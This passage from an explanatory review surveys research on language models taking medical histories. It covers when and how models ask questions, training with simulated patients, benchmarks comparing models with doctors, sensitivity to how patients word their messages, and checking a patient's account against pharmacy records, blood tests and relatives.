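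Choosing the most informative question each time does not always produce the best interview. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) compared this approach, which uses information gain alone, with a system in which a language model is given the calculated probabilities and the conversation and picks the question. Information gain alone did worse in six of eight comparisons and tied in one. The paper's explanation is that information gain is calculated only one question ahead. Asking whether someone takes any tablets, for instance, may reveal little about the diagnosis, but it allows the next question to be which ones.

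### Deciding when to ask

Language models tend to answer questions even when they lack the facts they need. *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could wait until they had enough information. It used medical exam questions with all the patient details hidden except age, sex and presenting complaint. A second model had the full record and used it to answer questions from the model being tested, which could ask for more information or choose an answer at any point.

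Most of the models asked nothing in most cases, and the option to ask lowered accuracy across all the models by an average of 11.3% in relative terms. GPT-3.5 scored 55.8% with the whole record, 45.6% when it had to answer from the opening facts, and 42.2% when it could ask questions. Today's models would do much better, but the experiment is still useful for showing what went wrong.

The models received different instructions but no training. The best version rated its confidence on a five-point scale and wrote out its reasons. It did this three times, averaged the ratings, and asked another question if the average was too low. It was 22.3% more accurate, in relative terms, than the version that simply chose between asking and answering. This closed about half of the accuracy gap between having only the opening facts and having the full record.

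Writing out reasons improved the questions more than the decision about when to ask them. In one case, the model noted that the patient had listed current medicines but had not mentioned any liver disease, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine. Part of the original problem was also how the model read the conversation. When the team deleted repeated questions and rewrote GPT-3.5's interviews as paragraphs, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points with no new information from the patient.

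The confidence rating is the model's estimate of whether it has enough information, and a false answer from the patient can raise it as easily as a true one. The simulated patient in Li, Balachandran and colleagues' study was unlikely to reveal this weakness, because it answered with facts selected from the record.

### Learning to ask from clinical notes

Clinical notes are much easier to obtain than recordings. *Note2Chat* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) turned hospital discharge notes on 4,972 patients into practice interviews. For each note, a language model extracted the findings from the history of the present illness, built a decision tree linking them to possible diagnoses, and wrote a conversation that followed the tree. A second pass checked for missing findings and for places where the doctor seemed to know something the patient had not yet mentioned.

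The team then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three stages. First, it learned from the written conversations. These were too tidy, because every question got a useful reply. So the model next interviewed a simulated patient many times and trained on the interviews that reached the right diagnosis and uncovered the most findings. Finally, the team trained it to prefer the better of two possible next steps. A question scored 1 if it brought out a new finding from the note and 0 otherwise. A diagnosis scored higher if the right condition was near the top of the list and if the interview had uncovered more of the findings.

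| Model | Findings in the note that it uncovered | Right diagnosis ranked first | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 15.7% | 38.8% | 10.3 |
| After the written conversations | 37.5% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| After its own best interviews | 44.8% | 60.8% | 20.5 |
| After preference training | 46.2% | 70.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 33.2% | 49.0% | 22.9 |

The last stage raised diagnostic accuracy by nine points but barely increased the share of findings uncovered, so much of the gain came from shorter interviews and better conclusions rather than fuller histories. The test also favoured the trained model, because the 500 test patients had the same ten conditions as the training patients, such as pneumonia, heart failure and cellulitis (a skin infection), and GPT-4o had no chance to learn that only those ten were likely. A comparison with one clinician on 20 cases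 found similar performance, but it is too small to support firm conclusions.

A more basic problem is that the scoring gives a question no credit if its answer is missing from the note, even if the original doctor should have asked it. The model therefore learns to recover what clinicians wrote down and repeats their oversights.

### Rewarding the outcome of a whole case

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a small open model on published cases of rare disease. This model can question and examine a simulated patient, order tests, consult specialists and search the medical literature, and a typical case takes 20 to 30 decisions. The model first learned from 1,287 examples, mostly from stronger models. It then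 made nine attempts at each practice case, and training favoured the attempts and individual steps that did better than the others.

The score depends on the final diagnosis and the evidence behind it. If the case includes images, a correct diagnosis earns 0.10 when the model has obtained none of the specialists' reports on them, 0.55 when it has obtained a quarter, and 1.00 when it has obtained all of them. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, however thorough the investigation. This discourages lucky guesses and stops the model from collecting points just by ordering everything.

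Accuracy on 2,500 test cases rose from 24.7% after training on the examples to 37.1% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 54.2%. The share of available test findings that the model obtained rose from 57% to 73%. But the score gives no separate credit for a good history, so a patient's answer affects it only if it changes the diagnosis. Late in training, the model asked the patient only about four questions per case, out of a maximum of ten, and took about 14 steps in the examination and testing phase. Tests may well deserve most of the effort in rare diseases, but it is unclear from these results whether the model learned to interview well.

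Different training conditions can encourage longer interviews. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), which allows up to 60 turns, the median encounter grew from 18 to 23 turns during training. The trained model also looked beyond patients' requests. In one case, it spent ten turns establishing the patient's risk factors for blood vessel disease before escalating care, which the original model had failed to do. This skill is useful because real patients often open with a request rather than a symptom. It requires the model to notice that a patient's account is incomplete, which is easier than noticing that it is wrong.

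### Following a script

A system can also take its questions from published medical guidance. Reis, Henriques and colleagues (2025), in *Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews*, started with 1,020 diagnostic algorithms from the journal *American Family Physician*. A language model turned the algorithms' steps into plain questions, and software grouped similar ones. The team kept 11 general questions to open every interview, about topics such as the main complaint, medicines, allergies and family illness.

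After each reply, a language model decides whether the topic needs follow-up questions. If a patient mentions discomfort without details, the model might ask where the discomfort is and how long it has lasted. The system finishes one line of questioning before starting another, so the patient doesn't have to switch back and forth between questions about the heart and the stomach. It stops after covering a set number of its ten topics, usually all ten, or eight in routine cases.

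This system has no training signal, and the team did not measure whether it improved diagnosis. Five doctors, but no patients, tried it and gave the patient's version 86 out of 100 for usability. The fixed opening questions make it easy for a doctor to see what the system will ask, and nobody has to trust a model's estimate of its own certainty. But the system only counts the topics covered, so it treats the medicines topic as complete even when a patient forgets an antidepressant and replies "no medicines". For the same reason, it may keep asking about family illness when the diagnosis is already clear.

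### How Google trained AMIE, and what it changed for the clinic

Tu and colleagues had far more real conversations to train on than most researchers. AMIE's training mixture included 89,027 transcripts of American consultations, licensed from a research organisation and averaging about 150 turns. But the transcripts didn't cover enough conditions, and they were full of interruptions, slang and unexplained references. The team therefore added simulated conversations in which AMIE played every part.

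For each condition, the system searched the web for typical patients, symptoms and treatments, and wrote a vignette. One copy of AMIE then played the patient and another the doctor, while a third determined when the conversation was over. A fourth, given the true diagnosis, critiqued the doctor's empathy, accuracy and questions, and the doctor then interviewed the same patient again. After two rounds, the team fine-tuned AMIE on the improved conversations and repeated the process with the new version. Each cycle produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

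AMIE therefore learns from the critic's advice through the conversations that advice shapes. AMIE rated the conversations after criticism higher than those before it. Although it was rating its own conversations, its ratings agreed with specialists' ratings about as well as the specialists agreed with one another. In tests with actors, AMIE gathered about as much information as the doctors and interpreted it better, so the evidence that this training produced a better questioner is weaker than the headline results suggest.

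When the doctor repeats an interview, it still has its earlier conversation with the patient, so it already has some of the answers, and the critic has the diagnosis. Some of the improved questions may therefore look sensible only with hindsight. Tu and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated patients did not cover the full range of backgrounds, personalities and motivations.

For a later study with real patients, Google changed the method considerably. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning. The team refined its instructions using clinicians' feedback and conversations with AI-simulated patients. Throughout the interview, the system keeps an updated summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis, a list of missing information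 and a draft plan. It works through five phases:

1. It greets the patient and establishes basic details and the presenting complaint.
2. It takes the history, choosing questions according to the diagnoses it is considering and the information it lacks.
3. It tests those diagnoses with further questions, then summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.
4. It presents possible diagnoses and next steps for the patient to discuss with a clinician.
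5. It answers remaining questions and may revise its assessment until the patient ends the conversation.

The study didn't test a version without the phases, so it can't show how much they improved the interview. Reading the summary back is sensible because it could catch a misread date or a misunderstood word. It is much less likely to catch errors that began with the patient, because someone who sincerely believes that an illness started last month will confirm that date.

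### Practising on patients who are never wrong

Most of these systems learned or refined their questioning with simulated patients whose answers came straight from a record:

| System | When the record contains the answer | When it doesn't | When the doctor repeats a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediQ | Patient gives the matching facts | Patient can't answer | Instructions discourage it |
| Note2Chat | Patient gives the facts in plain words | "I don't know" | Patient objects that the doctor has already asked |
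| TrustMed-RL | Patient gives the facts unchanged | Patient is unsure or doesn't know | Patient gives the same answer, and instructions discourage it |
| AMIE's self-play | Patient answers honestly | No stated rule | Critic discourages it |

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a more recent project on training models to ask questions, uses the same kind of simulated patient. Its instructions call the patient "truthful", and if the record has no answer, the patient tells the doctor not to ask again. These rules stop the patient from inventing symptoms, and TrustMed-RL's doctor learns that "I don't know" is different from "no". But a real person who has forgotten a symptom usually says "no", which these simulated patients almost never do.

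The rules also teach the model that checking an answer wastes a turn. In the earlier example, suppose the patient has said "yes" to the symptom, and the doctor asks again in a way that gives the patient a fresh chance to answer correctly. If the patient's errors are independent, the second question provides about 0.06 bits, as much as the first. If the patient is always truthful, or always gives the same answer, it provides no information, so a model that learns only from such patients gains nothing by checking. In a real clinic, the value would be somewhere in between, and a question from a different angle would usually be better than a repeat.

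In one of Note2Chat's sample interviews, the patient first reports chest pain "since yesterday", then answers the next question by saying it began about four days ago. The model records both answers and moves on to past illnesses without asking which is right. We can't tell from one conversation how often this happens, but Zhou and colleagues chose this one to show how well the model follows up on what patients tell it.

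*VeriSim* (2026) makes simulated patients less obliging by adding six adjustable kinds of communication problem, but it does so to test models rather than train them. It checks every reply against the patient's record before the doctor sees it, so the facts stay the same as the communication gets worse. Patients who are hard to understand are a useful test, but they don't teach a model how to respond to a clear statement that is false.

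The closest attempt at the missing training is *CoE-Agent* (November 2026). Its simulated patient has beliefs that change in response to the doctor's questions, test orders and conclusions. The patient can reply, add something or correct the doctor, and an early mistake by the doctor can distort what the patient believes later. The doctor model trains against this patient, which should discourage it from planting ideas the way Loftus's questions did. However, these distortions come from the doctor's own conduct, and learning to avoid causing them may not help a model detect a false memory that the patient arrived with or something the patient is hiding.

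Even a simulated patient whose beliefs can change may be too predictable. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients tended to answer at the typical level for their condition and its severity, and varied less than real people. Larger models and different instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. If simulated patients also vary too little in how they misreport their histories, a model that learns from them could learn what the average patient forgets and still be unprepared for someone who forgets something else.

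TrustMed-RL trained a model to question one kind of evidence, the images it requested. In some practice cases, the developers replaced a requested image with one showing the wrong part of the body or the wrong type of scan, and rewarded the model for noticing. This reward did not guarantee that the model got better at spotting bad evidence. The model caught 92% of wrong scan types before reinforcement learning and 82% afterwards, while its rate for wrong body parts fell from 73% to 53%. It also became less likely to raise false alarms, and Zhan and colleagues warn that the versions before and after reinforcement learning did not encounter the same errors, which complicates the comparison.

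Doing the same for a patient's account would need a simulated patient with two records, one of what happened and one of what the patient believes or is willing to say. The patient would answer from the second, and the training score would depend on the first. Comparing patients' accounts with pharmacy records could give realistic error rates for medicines, though not for symptoms. The score would also need a penalty for each extra question, or the model might learn to keep questioning patients who had told the truth the first time.

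## What tests with simulated patients show

Researchers also use simulated patients to test models. They can give a model the same case twice, once as a finished vignette and once as a patient to question, to see how much accuracy it loses when it has to collect the facts itself. Simulated patients save time. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* that 10,000 simulated interviews take two or three days of computing and about 15 hours of experts' time, compared with about 1,150 hours if people played the patients and judged the results.

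### How far accuracy falls when the model has to ask

Johri and colleagues' method, CRAFT-MD, uses 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 from MedQA and 200 skin cases. One model plays the patient and answers in everyday language from the vignette. The model under test asks questions until it is confident of a diagnosis. A third model compares its diagnosis with the reference diagnosis, and doctors check a sample of the conversations. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all now long out of date.

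| What the model had to go on | GPT-4, four answers to choose from | GPT-4, no answers offered | GPT-3.5, no answers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% | 37.5% |
| Its own conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% | 16.9% |
| That conversation, rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% | 17.4% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% | 12.3% |

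When GPT-4 had to interview a simulated patient, its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points with answer choices and 22 points without them. The small models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, both scored 6.6% when interviewing without answer choices.

A model might lose accuracy because it never got the facts, or because it could not piece them together from a long conversation. When GPT-4 had no answers to choose from, rewriting its conversation as a paragraph added less than one percentage point, so most of the loss came from facts that never came up. Asking questions raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 26.4%, only about a third of the way to its score on the whole vignette. Some of the missing facts were hard to get by asking, because exam vignettes usually include examination findings and blood results, while the instructions told the model to ask about symptoms, past illness, medicines and family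 history.

*AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by adding an examiner, a model that gives out test results on request. Its cases came from 506 Chinese medical records, and the models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese models Wenxin-4.0 and Qwen-Max. After each interview, GPT-4 compared the tested model's report with the record. On diagnosis, reasoning and treatment, the interviewing models scored less than half as high as GPT-4 did when it received the whole record at once. Letting several models discuss a case narrowed the gap but did not close it.

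The comparison overstates how much the weaker models lose by having to ask questions, because their gap also includes the difference between them and GPT-4. The examiner could also mislead a model by reporting no abnormality when the record contained no result for a test. A sensible test that the original doctors never ordered therefore always came back normal.

In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 15 newer models. They turned 1,387 diagnostic cases, mostly from exams and a medical journal, into records with slots for 24 kinds of fact. Each model diagnosed the cases once from the full record and once by questioning a simulated patient for up to 20 turns, with no answers to choose from. All 15 scored lower in conversation, by 13 to 39 points.

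| Model | Accuracy with the full record | Accuracy in conversation | Share of the recorded facts its questions brought out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 26% |
| GLM-5 | 64.7% | 31.2% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 30% |
| HuatuoGPT (a medical model) | 60.6% | 35.9% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.3% | 36.4% | 12% |

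The 15 models kept between 37% and 60% of their full-record accuracy, and GPT-4 kept 54% of its accuracy in CRAFT-MD. The two tests use different cases and patients, so these figures cannot show whether models improved at interviewing, but they suggest the problem persisted as models got better at written cases. The best models of late 2026 are ahead of all 15 and may lose less accuracy.

Collecting more facts was not associated with better diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 collected twice as many as Kimi-K2.5 but diagnosed far fewer cases correctly. The fact count weights every fact equally, so a minor detail adds as much as the one that settles the diagnosis. Longer interviews didn't help much either, because accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns.

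Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 wrong diagnoses by three of the models. In 30% of them, the model had never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with heart failure gets breathless when lying flat. In 40%, the model hedged or gave general advice about tests, even when it had enough evidence to commit to a diagnosis. Some of this hedging may be appropriate, because a doctor who has only the history often should name two possibilities and order a test. The scoring accepts only one diagnosis, so it may overstate the models' errors.

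### Doctors on the same kind of test

Doctors are also less accurate when they have to ask for information, so a model's fall in accuracy is more informative when compared with a doctor's. Mohamed and colleagues gave 60 hard cases to three resident physicians (doctors in specialist training), who questioned the same simulated patient as five of the models. The residents correctly diagnosed 48% of the cases in an average of seven turns, and the models 27% in an average of 12. The five models did not include Kimi-K2.5, the best interviewer. The residents did not diagnose the cases from full records, so the result shows that they interviewed better than these models, but not that their accuracy fell less when they had to ask.

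In Google's test of AMIE, the model outperformed primary care doctors. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports the final version of the study, which used 159 scenarios instead of the original 149. Patient actors in Canada and India worked through each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists then judged the diagnoses and the conversations. AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first more often than the doctors did. The specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

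AMIE diagnosed about as well from transcripts of the doctors' interviews as from its own interviews, and better than the doctors themselves. This is evidence that AMIE was better at interpreting the facts rather than at gathering them. The comparison was scored by an automatic grader, whose scores closely followed the specialists'. Both the doctors and AMIE usually had enough information for a good list of diagnoses within the first ten turns.

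Typed chat may have held the doctors back. Doctors normally take histories in person, by telephone or by video, and use written messages for prescription refills and test results. The study's doctors had two practice sessions. In chat, they could not see patients or hear their voices, and AMIE's replies were much longer than theirs, which may have made AMIE seem more attentive. These differences cast doubt on the empathy ratings in particular. The chat format is a weaker explanation for the gap in diagnosis, because the actors typed about as many words to the doctors as to AMIE, and the doctors' transcripts were good enough for AMIE to work from. But no doctor consulted by telephone or video, so the study can't show how much more they would have learned that way.

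The scenarios also favoured a system that looks for disease. Only 13 of the 159 involved no new disease, whereas much of primary care involves ruling disease out. The doctors listed 5.4 possible diagnoses on average and AMIE listed ten, so AMIE had more chances to include the right one, though not to rank it first.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether doctors or models interview better, and they differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Google trained AMIE specifically for diagnostic interviews, while most of the models compared with the residents were general-purpose. The MedRoundsQA cases were deliberately difficult and required one exact diagnosis. Three residents are a very small sample of doctors.

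### Vague, misspelt and anxious messages

In the same two studies, the models did worse with patients who expressed themselves less well. In further tests, AMIE's diagnoses remained accurate across many personalities but got worse when the patient had low English literacy. Mohamed and colleagues gave each case to simulated patients who differed in education, fluency, occupation and mood, and kept the medical facts the same. Accuracy was seven or eight points higher with the most educated patients than with the least educated, and it was lower with patients who spoke broken English. Mood made only a modest difference.

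Education affects what patients choose to mention as well as their grammar. In one heart failure case, a less educated patient talked about eating too much salt, and the model diagnosed a stomach problem. The educated version of the same patient began with rapid weight gain and swelling, which led the model to ask about breathlessness at night.

*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle rambling patient descriptions. A language model wrote 3,600 patient accounts, each in a clear, a moderately muddled and a very muddled version. The researchers trained three small, older models on clear accounts and then tested them on the others. Accuracy fell from 97–98% on clear accounts to 79–87% on the most muddled.

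Part of that fall probably comes from added facts rather than style. In the published example, the clear account describes sensitive skin and dented nails, and the diagnosis is psoriasis. The most muddled version adds hives from a scarf, a high pollen count and a new cat, which all suggest an allergy and might well have misled a doctor too. The experiment therefore shows how models cope when patients mix in irrelevant or misleading facts, as real patients do, but not how well they cope with rambling alone.

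A more controlled test changes the wording but not the facts. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of change to questions from cancer patients' simulated messages and from a Reddit forum where people consult doctors. Some changes added typos, extra spaces or capital letters. One added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" to imitate anxious patients, and another added dramatic language such as "wow" and "really". Four models, including GPT-4, then decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test or referral.

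Models' answers vary even when the message stays the same, so the figures below show only the change beyond that variation. They are in percentage points and cover the question about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed towards staying at home | Wrongly changed towards staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
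| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent rise in advice to self-manage, but those figures count changes in both directions. The actual rise was closer to five percentage points. The models' overall accuracy did not change, because mistakes in the two directions offset each other, but wrongly telling a sick person to stay at home is usually the worse mistake.

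It is debatable whether hedging should count as irrelevant. A patient who "maybe" had chest pain has given weaker evidence than one who is sure of it, and a careful doctor would lower the likelihood ratio. The sensible response is to ask another question, but these models had to decide from a single message. It is harder to justify their response to dramatic language, because "wow" is not evidence of whether the pain is real. VG, the anxious patient who calls a sore knee excruciating, might get worse advice from these models than someone who described the same knee calmly.

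The team also tested conversations using the CRAFT-MD cases, where typos, extra spaces and similar changes cut diagnostic accuracy by about seven points. The team did not test hedging or dramatic language in these conversations, because clinicians had written the cases. The results therefore don't show how models handle an anxious patient whom they can question.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of change on 36 medical students, who each read only one version of any case. The students' choices were more consistent than the models' when the wording or the patient's gender changed. However, the measure of consistency, mutual information, may be unfair to the models. It measures how much the answer to one version reveals about the answer to the other, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer scores close to zero however consistent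 it is. These models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral.

The students' recommendations changed more than the models' when software had rewritten the case. After reading an AI-generated conversation or a summary of one, the students recommended more self-care and fewer tests than after reading the original vignette. The summaries may have contained errors. The summarising model was instructed to change nothing, but the example in its instructions turned a patient's remark that there was "no mention" of family heart disease into a statement that there was none, the same mistake a template makes when it fills in "no palpitations".

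### How researchers build a simulated patient

The simplest simulated patient is a model given a vignette and a short set of instructions. In the MedPerturb version of CRAFT-MD, the instructions are to answer only the specific question, in one sentence and everyday words, and to add no symptoms, so the patient never volunteers information.

Every design also needs a rule for questions that the record does not answer. In MedRoundsQA, the patient says "no" when asked about a symptom that the record does not mention, and "I don't know" when asked for other missing information. Answering "no" assumes that an unrecorded symptom is absent, which is safer with an exam case, where the author chose every detail, than with a real clinical note. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a script with separate labels for facts that are absent, facts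 the patient does not know and facts the patient is unsure about. If the source conversation never covered a point, the script has the model make up an answer. That keeps the conversation flowing, but the doctor may follow an invented clue.

More elaborate patients have personalities and limited memories. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *DischargeBench*, built 320 from hospital records to test how well models explain a treatment plan to people going home. Each patient combines:

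- the medical facts, such as diagnoses, medicines and family history
- one of five personalities: neutral, conscientious, anxious, distrustful, or inclined to play symptoms down
- an elementary, high school or college education
- low or high health literacy
- poor, partial or accurate recall of past illnesses and medicines

A second model checks each of the simulated patient's replies, corrects the patient if it drifts out of character, and can make it answer again. Anxious and distrustful patients understood less of the plan, whichever model explained it. In MedRoundsQA, by contrast, the patient's mood hardly affected diagnosis, perhaps because distrustful patients still answered every question.

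Of these designs, the recall setting comes closest to simulating a patient who gets things wrong, since a patient with poor recall may fill a gap with a guess. But the model playing the patient selects what to forget. Real patients forget in patterns. The Finnish women, for example, left out antidepressants more often than diuretics, and a general instruction to have a poor memory is unlikely to reproduce such a pattern.

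Most designers have tried to build simulated patients that stick to the facts, and they have largely succeeded. When Fan and colleagues checked their simulated patient's answers by hand, between 98% and 99.7% were true to the record. This accuracy helps make comparisons between models fair.

### How simulated patients differ from people

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues compared ten models with actors in the role of the patient, using 21 acted consultations about breathing problems. Each model received the real doctor's lines one at a time, so it answered the same questions as the actor.

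The actors averaged 12.9 words per turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0, Llama 3.3 70B 38.9 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 41.3, while an older model, Mixtral, averaged 89.7. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were close to the actors' average, at 11.8 and 13.2 words. All ten models used fewer interjections and fillers than the actors, with 0.5 to 1.0 per turn against the actors' 1.1. The models' answers also stayed closer to the question, scoring 0.67 to 0.73 on one measure of similarity between question and answer, compared with 0.60 for the actors. The models sounded more emotional, too, with more fear, sadness and disgust, whereas 69% of the actors' answers were neutral.

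These differences could make an interview easier or harder. A simulated patient that uses 40 words where a person uses 13 may reveal three facts in answer to one question, but one that never strays from the question won't mention a clue the doctor failed to ask about. The comparison is also weakened by the doctor's fixed lines, because if the model's answer differed from the actor's, the next question might not follow from it.

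Patients with depression are harder to imitate. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, each under two sets of role-playing instructions, with human conversations about depression. The human patients averaged 18 words per message and the simulated ones between 64 and 319. More than 40% of the human patients were still stuck on their problems after 16 turns, while the simulated patients began to move on at around the third turn and became more positive in similar ways. In 92% of comparisons, twenty mental health professionals preferred the simulations that the benchmark ranked higher. They described the worse ones as too polished and self-aware. The instructions mattered more than the choice of model, and larger models were often less realistic than smaller ones.

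Patients who improve this quickly could make a poor counsellor look effective. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which over-cooperative simulated users inflated the scores of the systems being tested, but did not measure the effect themselves. In history-taking, scores would be inflated in the same way if a patient revealed an embarrassing fact the first time anyone asked, because a clumsy question would score as well as a tactful one.

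### Actors are stand-ins too

Neither comparison included real patients. The breathing consultations were acted, and the conversations about depression came from actors and online volunteers. Actors are probably closer to patients than models are, as the comparison of Indian consultations suggested. But actors have learned their answers. They can hesitate over when the pain began, but they do not sincerely believe a wrong date, and they have no reason to fear what the doctor will think of them. The doctors compared with AMIE did not have to deal with mistaken beliefs or fears like these either.

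The findings that hold up best compare a model with itself on the same facts. If a model diagnoses a case from a written summary but misses it after interviewing the patient itself, the summary's author did some work that the model could not, regardless of how realistic the simulated patient was. Likewise, advice that changes when someone adds typos is unreliable whether a real or simulated patient wrote the message. The scores are much less likely to carry over to a clinic, and so is AMIE's lead over doctors who were also consulting by text, which only trials with real people can test.

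It is unclear whether models would score lower with real patients. Patients forget, hold back and misunderstand, which makes a model's task harder. But they also know far more about themselves than any vignette contains, so they might usefully answer questions that the vignette's author never thought of.

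## Checking the patient's account against other sources

If a patient has misremembered a fact, another source may contain it even though better questions can't recover it. A doctor or a model can look at old records and pharmacy data, ask a relative, or use measurements from the patient's home. How much this helps depends largely on whether the second source could be wrong for the same reason as the patient.

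### What a second report adds

In the earlier example, 10% of patients have the disease. The symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. Patients say "yes" 70% of the time if they have the symptom and 10% of the time if they don't. These errors cut the likelihood ratio of a "yes" from 8 to about 3.6. Suppose the patient's wife also says "yes", and that she makes mistakes at the same rates as he does but independently of him.

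1. If he has the symptom, both say "yes" 70% × 70% = 49% of the time. If he doesn't, both say "yes" 10% × 10% = 1% of the time.
2. Among people with the disease, two "yes" answers therefore occur in 80% × 49% + 20% × 1% = 39.4% of cases.
3. Among people without it, they occur in 10% × 49% + 90% × 1% = 5.8% of cases.
4. The likelihood ratio is 39.4 ÷ 5.8 = 6.8.
5. The odds of disease rise from 1 to 9 to 6.8 to 9, a probability of 6.8 ÷ 15.8 = 43%.

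A second "yes" from the patient himself usually adds much less, because his errors tend to repeat. In the third row of the table, half of patients repeat their first answer and the other half answer afresh.

| After the patient's first "yes" | Likelihood ratio | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 3.6 | 29% |
| Patient says "yes" again, and errors always repeat | 3.6 | 29% |
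| Patient says "yes" again, and half of patients repeat themselves | 4.5 | 33% |
| Independent source says "yes" | 6.8 | 43% |
| Independent source says "no" | 1.8 | 17% |

When the two sources conflict, the chance of disease is still above the original 10%. In this example, people miss a real symptom more often than they report a false one, so the patient's "yes" counts for more than his wife's "no". Believing only the patient would give 29%, and believing only his wife would give 5.3%.

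### Reading the account back

Reading a summary back to the patient, as Google's AMIE does, takes little effort but adds no new source, so it mostly catches the interviewer's errors rather than the patient's. The AMIE studies did not measure how many errors this step caught.

Better evidence comes from patients who read their own notes and reported mistakes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, sorted 356 descriptions of mistakes that patients considered very serious. A pianist had gone to the doctor because of hand pain, and the note said there was none. Another patient had been sober for six years, but the record still listed social drinking. In 23 cases, the note described a different patient. A doctor reading only the note might not notice any of these mistakes.

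Patients whose education ended with high school were about 40% less likely to report a serious mistake in their notes than those with a four-year degree. This is probably because they noticed fewer mistakes, not because their notes were better. A spoken read-back in plain words might work better for them than a written note.

### Prescriptions, packets and blood tests

Medication reconciliation means comparing a patient's list of medicines with other sources and resolving the differences. Researchers have studied it more than other cross-checks, partly because a medicine leaves several traces:

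| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing record | What a doctor ordered | Medicines from other clinics, purchases without a prescription, orders nobody cancelled |
| Pharmacy data | What the patient collected | Whether the patient took it, or a doctor said to stop |
| Packets | What the patient has at home | Whether the patient still takes it |
| Blood test | What is in the body | Drugs outside the test or already cleared |

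Errors in medication lists can lead doctors to miss a diagnosis. *Involvement of Pharmacists in the Emergency Department to Correct Errors* covers 735 emergency patients whose medicines had harmed them. Pharmacists found at least one error in the doctor's medication list for 93.1% of them. Of the 1,047 medicines involved in the harm, 23.1% were missing from the doctors' lists, and a doctor is unlikely to suspect a drug without knowing the patient takes it.

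Shared national records can also be wrong. Andersen, Gemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Medicines Reconciliation in the Emergency Department*, checked Denmark's shared record of prescriptions and dispensing for 100 emergency patients. The record differed from what 81 of them were taking. Of the 240 differences, 65% were orders for medicines the patient no longer took and 12% were missing orders. The error rate was 72% lower among patients who had help dispensing their medicines, probably because Danish care staff work directly from the record. The pharmacists relied partly on what patients told them, so in some cases the patient may have been mistaken and the record correct.

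A blood test can check both the medical record and the patient's account. *Medication adherence, medical record accuracy, and medication exposure in real-world patients* (Ryan, Morrison and colleagues, 2017) reports tests for 38 drugs in leftover blood samples from 821 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Of the medicines listed or detected, 46% were both on the patient's recorded list and in the blood, 30% were only on the list, and 23% were only in the blood. Paracetamol, which people can buy without a prescription, was in the blood of 127 patients whose records didn't mention it. Some of the undetected drugs may have been taken but already left the body, since several of those tested clear within hours. Several of the researchers worked for the company that ran the tests.

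Pharmacists can take more careful medication histories, but this is slow. In *A multicentre, double-blind, randomised, controlled, parallel-group study*, pharmacists' histories reduced discrepancies by 33% and took a median of 29.5 minutes per patient. Of their patients, 60.7% still had at least one discrepancy.

Showing the packets to a camera could save some of that time. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had pharmacists act out 100 medication interviews while wearing smart glasses, in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. A Google model recorded 98% of the details correctly from video and 81% from the audio alone. For the strength and form of each medicine, the figures were 97% and 28%, because people seldom say these details aloud. The actors had a packet for every medicine, but the pharmacists in the randomised trial often had none.

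### Asking a relative

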